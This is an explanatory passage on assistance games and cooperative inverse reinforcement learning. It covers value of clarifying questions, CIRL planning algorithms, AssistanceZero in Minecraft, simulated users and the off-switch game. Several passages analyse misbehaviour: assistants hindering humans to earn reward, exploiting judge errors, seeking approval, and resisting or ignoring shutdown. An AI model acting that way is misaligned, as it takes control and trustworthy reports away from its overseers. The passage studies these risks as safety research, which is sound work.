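In simulations, the assistant's regret fell within a few episodes to well below that of standard IRL, which saw only the person's response to one initial policy. Bayesian versions showed the same pattern when the person was noisy (β = 10) and the assistant did not know how rational the person was. More observations in the same maze helped, but new mazes helped much more. These results are averages of 5 or 10 runs with simulated people who always understood the maze they were in. Real users would need to see what the assistant is going to do before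 they could respond as well.

An assistant with little influence over the person's situation has to rely more on questions. One with a lot of influence might learn by withholding information, which makes it harder for people to stay in control.

### Learning and helping in one process

Many systems learn a reward function first and then act on it. Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, compared this with the assistance game in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. In the assistance game, a single planner handles both learning and acting, so it can plan to ask a question later and wait for the answer before choosing its next step.

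In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose it is four o'clock, Alice gets home at six, and making the crust and baking the filled pie take an hour each. The right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour Alice waits subtracts 1.

| Plan | Pie ready | Expected reward |
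|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | 6 o'clock | 3.3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 8 o'clock | 8 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then fill it | 7 o'clock | 9 |

A system that finishes learning before it acts can carry out only the first two plans. According to Shah, alternating between the two stages, say ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, does not solve the problem either. While acting, the system plans as though it will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to leave the crust empty.

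A single planner can also work out which questions matter. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn a person's entire reward function before starting work. It asks when they like to have dinner, then what colour they would paint their house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer gives information about θ, but a robot that considers its own future actions can see that the answer about aliens will probably never affect what it does, so it can leave that question until aliens are coming.

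Sometimes the assistant can help without asking. If Alice is in the kitchen collecting ingredients for a pie, a robot can see what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl. A system that learns from complete demonstrations would have to watch her make the whole pie and could only help the next time.

This affects the value of a question, because acting now may not be the best alternative to asking. *Proactive Service Agents* compares asking with the best plan without the question, which may involve waiting. In the example with A and B, suppose the right choice will become obvious in an hour and the delay lowers the payoff by 1. Waiting then yields 9, so a perfect answer now is worth 1 instead of 6.

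*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) extends the idea to an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decisions to the person. While helping, the assistant learns about the person's biases as well as their reward function, and reduces its uncertainty about them where that uncertainty affects its advice.

Shah's comparison assumes an ideal planner, which a real system can only approximate. It also covers only how a system behaves after training, so it doesn't settle how to train one. A developer could train a system on human ratings and still get one that makes the crust and waits for Alice.

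### Language models that ask

Ordinary training gives language models little reason to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if raters judge one reply at a time, a model learns to produce replies that look good immediately, which discourages clarifying questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead uses simulated continuations of the conversation to train models to collaborate over several turns. In its user study, people wrote a document with an assistant and rated it from 1 to 10 every three exchanges. The instructions reserved 3 or 4 for assistants that often misunderstood and needed repeated clarification, and listed helpful follow-up questions that moved the document forward as a reason to give 7 or 8. This scale separates useful questions from tiresome ones, but it measures the person's experience, which can be pleasant even when the conversation produces the wrong document.

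In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) measure how many missing details an assistant recovers by asking questions. They start with a very detailed description of an image and use a language model to split it into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They hide some of the details and turn the rest into a short request. A simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. When the questions end, the assistant writes a description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains. If it recovers two of three hidden details, it scores 0.67.

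They used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with simulated users of varying patience. In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to match reference images across a total of 456 sessions. The trained assistant helped them get significantly closer than the untrained model did, with significantly fewer questions and less time. This is good evidence that questioning skills learned from simulated users carry over to real ones. But the participants had a definite picture to aim for, unlike someone who is still deciding what they want.

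The reported score counts every hidden detail equally, so it does not quite measure the value of a question. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table matters more than the food. They also computed a score that weights details by importance. It ranked every evaluation in the same order as the reported score, so counting details equally made little difference here. However, a language model chose the weights without information about what any real user wanted the image for.

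*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method that computes the value of each question during the conversation without changing the model's training. REVOIR prompts a language model to list several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answer under each interpretation, updates the scores and estimates the reward of the best action that follows. It then compares this estimate with the expected reward of acting immediately, including the chance of a correction if the task allows one. The user can set the penalties for reading a question, answering it and receiving the wrong result.

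The paper tested REVOIR on two tasks with simulated users. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask about that task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than a version that always asked. More questions cannot make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse if asking carries no penalty, so part of REVOIR's advantage probably comes from choosing better questions and actions. In a task with ambiguous factual questions, asking often had no advantage when the user could easily correct a wrong answer.

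Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. They asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased, even though more thinking cannot reveal a preference the user has not expressed. *Act or Clarify* (2026) describes people as weighing caution against the pressure to act when they decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A model that reasons longer without estimating the value of a question may become more committed to its first interpretation.

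### How questioning goes wrong

An assistant can ask too much even if its questions are useful on average. In the office-supplies game, the two useful questions are together worth 17.78, but the second is worth only 0.28. If each question carries a penalty of 1, asking the second loses 0.72. The assistant has to subtract the penalty from each question's value separately. It should also usually ask the most valuable question first, because people may stop answering.

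A designer can find questions that change nothing by recording what the assistant plans to do before each question and comparing it with what the assistant does afterwards. The comparison needs many cases because a useful question can still leave the plan unchanged most of the time. In the example with A and B, a perfect answer does so seven times in ten, yet the question is worth 6. A question that almost never changes the plan, even when the stakes are high, is a good candidate for removal.

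Leading questions are harder to detect because the answers look informative. Suppose the assistant asks, "You want A, don't you?" Everyone who wants A says yes, but so do 60 per cent of those who want B, out of politeness or haste. The assistant is then right 82 per cent of the time and earns 6.4 on average, so the question is worth 2.4 instead of 6. If the assistant treats every yes as proof that the person wants A, it becomes certain of A when the probability is only 0.80.

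The designer can check for this by asking half of the users the opposite question, "You want B, don't you?" If the wording has no effect, the shares of people who say yes to each version will add up to 100 per cent. If the same proportion of people who want A agree to B out of politeness, the shares are 88 and 72 per cent, a total of 160. Simulated users may not reveal the problem. M R and colleagues' simulated user, for example, has instructions to answer from the full description, so a leading question should work as well as a neutral one during training.

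An assistant can also ask too little because it is overconfident. If it puts the probability of A at 0.95 when 0.7 would be justified, it values a perfect answer at 1 when the answer is really worth 6. If asking reduces the reward by 2, it will then decide not to ask, even though it should. A β that is too high can cause this overconfidence.

The calculation is least reliable when the true objective is missing from the assistant's list. An assistant that has considered only A and B, and is sure of A, assigns every question zero value, even if the person wants C. REVOIR reduces this risk by letting the language model propose new interpretations during the conversation, but it still cannot value an answer that none of its simulated users would give. When a mistake would be serious, a designer can require an open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", even if the assistant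 calculates that the answer will not matter.

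## Computing and training the assistant's policy

The robot that baked Alice's pie had three plans, few enough to compare by hand, but most tasks have far too many for that. In an assistance game, the human's best policy and the assistant's also depend on each other, so one has to solve for both at once.

### Why two players are harder than one

A policy has to specify an action for every history the agent might see. Suppose an assistant with two actions has watched a person choose between two options five times. There are 32 possible histories, and 2³², or about four billion, ways to assign an action to each. A sixth observation squares that number. An exhaustive search would also have to pair each of these policies with every policy the human might use.

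Computer scientists call the general problem a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents share a reward, but each sees things the others do not. When two robots search a building with separate cameras, for example, each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. General algorithms for it take doubly exponential time, which grows like the count of policies above.

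An assistance game has a simpler structure because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.

### Handing both policies to a coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this structure to reduce the game to a single-agent problem. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ.

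1. The coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule for the human, which lists an action for each value of θ.
2. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees the action and revises its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

In the coffee-and-tea game, the human can speak or stay silent and θ has two values, so there are four rules. Speaking only when the human wants tea earns 9.6 on average, and speaking only when the human wants coffee earns 9.4. Never speaking earns 6, and always speaking earns 5. The coordinator therefore picks the first rule.

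The human's rule also determines what the assistant learns from each action. Under the best rule, silence raises the assistant's probability of coffee from 0.6 to 1, while under "never speak" it leaves the probability at 0.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the observed action.

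The coordinator is a single agent that cannot fully see the world, so its problem is a POMDP. Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper states that this POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that the coordinator can match the reward of any policy pair in the original game. A kitchen with 100 states and four possible recipes gives 400 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include what each player has seen. If two players had each made ten private yes-or-no observations, there would be about a million possible combinations of observations for every state of the kitchen.

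There is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the human's actions depend on these and on θ itself. If two histories lead to the same state and belief, the assistant can therefore act the same way after both.

The reduction assumes that both players adopt the coordinator's policies before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, but suggest that the computed policies might help people learn to teach better. Without such an agreement, the two players may use opposite codes, as in the office-supplies game.

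### Planning without listing the human's rules

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a great many actions, because each action includes a complete rule for the human. With ten drinks and ten things the human can do, there are ten billion rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids listing them.

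A planner can solve a POMDP by working backwards from the last step. It stores the value of each possible plan under each value of θ, then uses those numbers to evaluate plans that start one step earlier. This step backwards is called a Bellman update. Applied directly to the coordinator's problem, it tries every rule for the human. But a plan for the assistant already specifies the response to each human action, and the human knows θ, so the planner can find the human's best action for each θ separately:

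value of a plan under θ = reward now + γ × [the highest expected value, over the human's actions, of the plan the assistant follows after that action]

In the coffee-and-tea game, the assistant has four plans.

| Assistant's plan | Human wants coffee | Human wants tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bring coffee | stays silent, 10 | stays silent, 0 | 6 |
| Coffee after silence, tea after speech | stays silent, 10 | speaks, 9 | 9.6 |
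| Tea after silence, coffee after speech | speaks, 9 | stays silent, 10 | 9.4 |
| Always bring tea | stays silent, 0 | stays silent, 10 | 4 |

The table does not list a rule for the human, but the best rule can be read from its second row. With ten drinks and ten human actions, the planner compares 100 numbers for each plan instead of checking ten billion rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for one update fall by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

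The method was tested on a cooking game in which a person and a robot prepare ingredients for a dish that only the person knows. With two ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has three actions.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
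| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method is about 3,500 times faster. This is much more than the factor of 27 for a single update because a planner that keeps fewer plans at one step has fewer to extend at the next. Adding ingredients makes the problem harder than adding recipes does, because the assistant needs a response to each action the human might take. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

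For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into planners that sample possible futures instead of examining every one. They solved one game with about 10¹⁰ states. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 samples, their planner reached an average value of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the standard version. The results varied a good deal between runs, with margins of about 0.2 on each figure.

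The modified update can also allow for human error. If people are Boltzmann-rational, the planner replaces the highest value in the formula with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to take each action. With β = 0.2, a person who wants coffee stays silent 90 per cent of the time and one who wants tea speaks 86 per cent of the time. The second plan is then worth 8.4 instead of 9.6, but it is still the best.

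The person may not follow the computed policy. In the optimal solution to one cooking game, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. Malik and colleagues tested their robots with simulated people. Some taught in this way, and others acted as if alone. With four recipes, the pairs made the right dish over 90 per cent of the time when the person taught, even if the person sometimes erred. When the person acted as if alone, the pairs succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the person was rational and about 40 per cent if not. A pilot study found some signs that real people teach a robot they are working with, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

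### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

If two players cannot agree on their policies beforehand, they may be able to learn them by playing repeatedly. Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse this case in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where both players see the reward after each round. They measure success by assistance regret:

α × [total reward of the best fixed policy pair, chosen in hindsight] − [total reward the players earned]

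Suppose a person rings a bell once or twice to ask for coffee, tea or juice, and each correct drink earns 1. Over 100 mornings, they want coffee 50 times, tea 30 times and juice 20 times. Because there are three drinks but only two signals, the best fixed pair uses one ring for coffee and two for tea, ignores juice, and earns 80. If the players earned 60, their regret is 20 when α is 1. When α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the benchmark is α times 80, or about 50.6, which is less than the 60 they earned.

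The lower benchmark is necessary because finding the best pair can be very hard. Leaving out the rarest drink is easy, but choosing what to bring is harder when the assistant brings trays that each satisfy several of six equally common wants.

| Tray | Wants it satisfies |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | d, e, f |
| 3 | b, c, d, e |

Two signals let the assistant use two trays. If it starts with the tray that satisfies the most wants, it takes tray 3, and adding either of the others satisfies only one more want, for a total of five. Trays 1 and 2 together satisfy all six. Trying every pair is easy here, but 100 trays and 20 signals give more than 10²⁰ combinations.

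This is the maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly adding the tray that satisfies the most remaining wants always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best total, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every coverage problem can be written as an assistance game in which the trays are the assistant's actions and the signals do not affect the reward. If an efficient pair of learners could approach a larger fraction of the best reward in every assistance game, one could run them on randomly drawn wants until they found a set of trays that exceeded the 1 − 1/e limit, and so solve an NP-hard problem.

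That would imply RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by an efficient randomised algorithm that may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes".

The 63 per cent guarantee is for the worst case. In the tray example, even the simple method gets five sixths of the best reward. The paper's general method is more elaborate because the human's action also affects the reward directly in most assistance games. It also relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each new response the assistant learns adds less when it already has many.

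### Why one player should change slowly

Two players who both learn quickly can repeatedly fail to coordinate. Suppose the person rings once for coffee and the assistant takes one ring to mean tea. Both notice the drink is wrong and switch codes, so the next drink is wrong too.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by giving the players different roles. The human computes a good policy pair from all the preferences so far, follows the human half, and rarely changes it. For each human action, the assistant runs a separate learning algorithm that recovers quickly when the best response changes. The assistant only needs to know which actions it can take and what reward it received. The players' regret is then at most the regret of the human's calculation, plus the reward the assistant loses while adapting to each change, plus a small term for bad luck.

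Over T rounds, the human changes policy roughly √T times. The loss from catching up grows like √(T × number of changes), or T^(3/4). If the players share a code for announcing changes, the total loss falls to about √T, and no algorithm can do better in the long run, except for logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the average loss per round reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with the code and after 100 million without it. No one yet knows whether the √T rate can be reached without a prior agreement.

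To announce a change, the human first performs a random sequence of actions that the players chose before the game, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With two signals, four responses and 10,000 rounds, the sequence takes 27 actions and the policy takes four more. The sequence has to be long so that it is unlikely to occur by accident.

At these figures, the guarantee is far from ordinary use. In a game of this size, the human's algorithm can change policy about 2,600 times, but at 31 rounds each, those changes would take longer than the whole game, so the bound is informative only in much longer games. It is also unrealistic to expect a person to ring a bell 27 times in a random order to change what they mean by one ring. The division of roles is easier to use. An assistant should adapt quickly to its user, and the user should keep a habit long enough for the assistant to learn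 it.

The guarantee also needs the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. Suppose an adversary knows how likely each player is to take each action, and picks the drink the person wants each morning. For coffee to succeed more than half the time, the assistant must answer one of the signals with coffee more than half the time, and the same is true for tea. These must be different signals, and there are only two, so juice then succeeds less than half the time whichever signal the person gives. The adversary can therefore always find a drink that succeeds at most half the time. The best fixed pair in hindsight would succeed at least two thirds of the time, so the players score at least one sixth of a point less per round on average than that pair, however long they learn. The guarantee also doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy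 theories.

### Training with more goals than anyone can list

The running time of these learning algorithms grows with the number of possible preferences. That is acceptable for a list of drinks, but Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It also has more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave up on computing an optimal pair of policies and trained a neural network to assist a simulated human whose policy was fixed.

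Keeping the simulated human's policy fixed reduces the assistant's problem to an ordinary POMDP. It also prevents the simulated human and the assistant from developing a private code during training that real users would not know. But the simulated human never learns to use the assistant better, as a real user might.

The assistant was first trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an assistant that is 40 per cent sure of a block loses 0.2 on average by placing it. Early in training its guesses are worse than that, so it stops building before it has learned to guess well. The reward also includes the human's blocks, which makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions helped.

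Laidlaw and colleagues then adjusted PPO by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for placing the right ones. They warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The table gives averages over 1,000 test games with houses not used in training.

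| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The first column alone does not show PPO's failure, because the house is about as complete with PPO as when the human builds alone. A designer should therefore also measure how much work the person has left to do. One PPO variant set the house back by 14 per cent.

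AssistanceZero, their own method, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules of the game and the reward for each outcome. An assistant knows neither how the human will move nor what the reward is, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

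- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks,
- how much reward to expect from here on,
- how likely each block type is in each cell of the finished house, and
- what the human will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many short continuations of the game. In each one, it picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward from the predicted house. If the network gives a wooden block in some cell a probability of 0.7, placing one there has an estimated reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the program adds the second head's estimate of the reward from the rest of the game and uses the total to update the values of the actions that led there. The actions it tries most often in simulation become the targets for training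 the first head.

The training program has access to the true house, so in every game it gives the third head the correct block for all 1,100 cells. This is a much clearer signal than a total reward, which combines the effects of the assistant's good and bad guesses with those of the human's work. Separate probabilities for each cell are enough here because the reward is a sum over cells. In a task where the parts have to fit together, such as writing software that runs only if all its functions are compatible, an assistant would also need to estimate which guesses go together.

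The search mattered only in training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off and let the first head choose the actions, the assistant built 27.3 per cent of the house, so the finished assistant takes little compute to run. Without memory, AssistanceZero built nothing useful, probably because it could no longer combine what it had seen into a belief about the house. The third head also tended to learn too much from the most recent houses, but a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions raised the share of the house built by the assistant from 18 to 25 per cent in a smaller test.

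### Choosing the simulated human

An assistant trained this way can only be as good as the simulated human it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, nine alone and nine with an expert player's help, and compared eight simulated humans with these recordings. The table shows the best of each kind. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people did.

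| Simulated human | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Imitates people | 9% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Imitates people, with search | 26% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 25% | 80% | 95% | |

The imitator predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulate over a long game. The third model uses a method called piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the imitator would do. Laidlaw and colleagues set the balance between the two so that the model built at about the same speed as people. Its predictions are slightly worse than the imitator's, but assistants trained with such models did best when tested with other simulated humans, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst.

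A designer should check a simulated user's behavior over whole games as well as its single predictions. If the simulated user finishes tasks much faster or slower than real people, the assistant will learn to help at the wrong moments, and a test with the same simulated user will not reveal the error.

### Building with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants using methods that resemble those used for current language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, and acted only when confident, much like code completion. The other then learned to imitate the expert helper in the recordings. With the piKL human, these assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent and reduced the human's block actions from 245 to 179.

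This comparison favours AssistanceZero somewhat. The imitating assistant had only nine recorded games with an expert helper to learn from, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. They did not train an assistant on human ratings, because a single move in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. Their results therefore do not show that assistance games beat the full method used for chatbots, which includes training on such ratings.

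Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each person built a different house, and built it five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied systematically between participants so that practice would not favour any condition. Only the participants, not the assistants, could see a transparent blueprint of the house. Nobody told the participants which assistant they were working with or whether the assistants differed.

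| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone, although results from 16 people and a one-sided test do not establish the size of the saving precisely. The difference in ratings between AssistanceZero and the imitating assistant is larger and more convincing. It suggests that an assistant can learn from simulated people how to help real ones, at least when the person has an exact goal in view and nobody can talk. The human expert, who did not see the blueprint either, was still clearly more helpful.

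### Training language models as assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a plan to do the same with language models, using the written task descriptions and language-model judge mentioned earlier. A second language model would play the user during training. They expect less deception than with human ratings, because an assistant that deceived the simulated user would still need a good score from a judge that has the task description.

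*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of research in which two versions of a model compete to produce the answer that people prefer. The game is zero-sum, and the aim is a model that wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. Unlike cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, this game does not include a user with a hidden goal, so the model has nothing to learn about θ during a conversation.

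Others have worked on parts of the assistance-game plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* formally defines a "conversational assistance game", in which the user's intent is a piece of text, but its method involves no training. M R and colleagues trained a model against simulated users in the image-matching study described in the previous section. They also mention UserRL, which trains assistants in multi-turn conversations with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and puzzles. They point out that this kind of reinforcement learning may need very many trial conversations, and that generating each one and updating a large model takes a lot of computation. That rules out learning mainly from real users, so the quality of the simulated users matters even more than in Minecraft.

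The simplest way to simulate a user is to prompt a language model to play one, but such users can be unrealistically patient. Suppose one assistant asks five questions and then completes 90 per cent of tasks, while another asks one question and completes 70 per cent. Training with a simulated user who never leaves would favour the first assistant. But if each question causes 10 per cent of the remaining real users to leave, the first assistant completes 0.9⁵ × 0.9, or 53 per cent, of tasks, and the second completes 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent.

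*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) addresses this by training a model on the user's side of real conversations. The model learns to write each user message from the conversation so far and a short statement of what the user wants, and learns when to end the conversation. In preliminary tests, models that received a general statement of intent were more useful than those that received no intent or every detail. A general statement is a problem in an assistance game because the reward depends on details. If θ specifies only that the user wants a birthday poem, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant found out whose birthday it is. A designer could give the judge a full description and the simulated user a general one, but then the simulated user could not answer questions about the missing details.

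Better simulated users seem to produce better assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators outperformed those trained with prompted ones. The paper's own simulators also evaluate the assistant after each turn from the user's point of view. These evaluations could reveal where a conversation goes wrong, but if a designer used them as the reward, the assistant would again learn to win approval instead of serving θ.

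A judge who knows θ can still make mistakes, and training will reinforce behaviour that exploits them. Suppose an assistant completes 60 per cent of tasks, and the judge wrongly passes a fifth of its failures. Its measured success rate is 68 per cent. Another assistant completes only 55 per cent, but its failures look convincing and the judge passes half of them. Its measured rate is 77.5 per cent, so training would favour it over the first. The designer can detect this by having people regularly check a sample of the conversations that the judge passed during training. Tests that run a program avoid some of these errors, but only for tasks that a test can capture.

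The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries to leave people with many choices, without inferring their goals or relying on a judge. When helping to write code, it learns to supply the longest continuation whose probability under another language model is above a threshold, so it writes the routine parts and the person makes the decisions. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.6, the assistant writes the first three, whose joint probability is 0.73, and leaves the fourth to the person.

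An assistant that acts only when it can predict the person's next action is much easier to train, because it needs only recordings of people working. But it will rarely do something useful that the person had not thought of, such as looking for a bug in code that they believe is finished. In Minecraft, an assistant of this kind built 2.3 per cent of the house. Code contains more routine than houses do, so the approach may work better for code. For tasks in which the person's goal should change what the assistant does, a designer still needs a model of θ, simulated users who pursue it realistically, and real people to test the result.

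## Deferring to people and keeping them informed

Even a well-trained assistant will sometimes be wrong about what its user wants, so people need to be able to stop it. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it usually can't achieve that objective once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

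### The off-switch game

Suppose an assistant is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It believes this is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is correct. The assistant can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so the human can switch it off first.

| The assistant's choice | Calculation | Expected reward |
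|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 | 2.4 |

Waiting beats acting by 2 because the human presses the switch exactly when the action would lose 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident which.

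This works only because the human's decision depends on the value of the action. If a faulty fuse cut the power half the time, waiting on the fuse would be worth 0.2, and the assistant would do better to act at once. When the assistant's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × [average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value] − |μ| × [probability that the human overrules the assistant]

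The subtracted part is what the assistant would lose if the human overruled it at random. The other part grows with the assistant's uncertainty. If the human makes no mistakes and the assistant's belief about the action's value has a mean of 1, waiting adds 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2.

### Human error and the assistant's confidence

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

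0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

Waiting is better than acting as long as e, the human's error rate, is below about 45 per cent. If the assistant is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 3.55 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.05e, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 6 per cent of the time.

| Assistant's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
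|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

Whenever acting looks better than switching off, the limit is

[expected loss the human could prevent] ÷ [that loss + the expected gain the human could block]

Refusing to defer can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. But an assistant that is wrongly confident would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation.

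A constant error rate may be too pessimistic about careful adults. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the Boltzmann model, in which people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. If β is 1, the human allows the good action 98 per cent of the time and the bad one 0.7 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 3.73, so even the assistant that is 95 per cent sure should wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also allows for humans who always pick the worse option. If a tenth of users were like that and the rest never made mistakes, the assistant's calculation would be the same as with e = 0.1.

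In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, making the assistant less sure than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value of its work. That value was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because an assistant that is unsure about everything cannot tell which action to propose.

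The assistant can also overestimate how often people err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as sending messages to the assistant, and considers people who cannot rank some of their options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that such people look irrational if they have to choose anyway, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose someone cannot rank the options in half of the questions they are asked. They answer those questions at random and err on 2 per cent of the rest. If the assistant treats every inconsistent answer as a mistake, it will estimate an error rate of 26 per cent. If it were 95 per cent confident in its own action, it would then stop deferring, even though this person would rarely misuse the switch. A designer can avoid this by letting people answer "I can't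 compare these" and leaving those answers out of the estimate.

### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a similar case. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, because of a bad connection or self-deception, Rob does better to book without asking.

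Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the result that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth objects that this result supports listening, which is different from deferring. If Alice's answer is misleading 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So an assistant can value information as much as the theory requires and still ignore an order to stop.

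The game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. If Rob's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to expect that to be easier.

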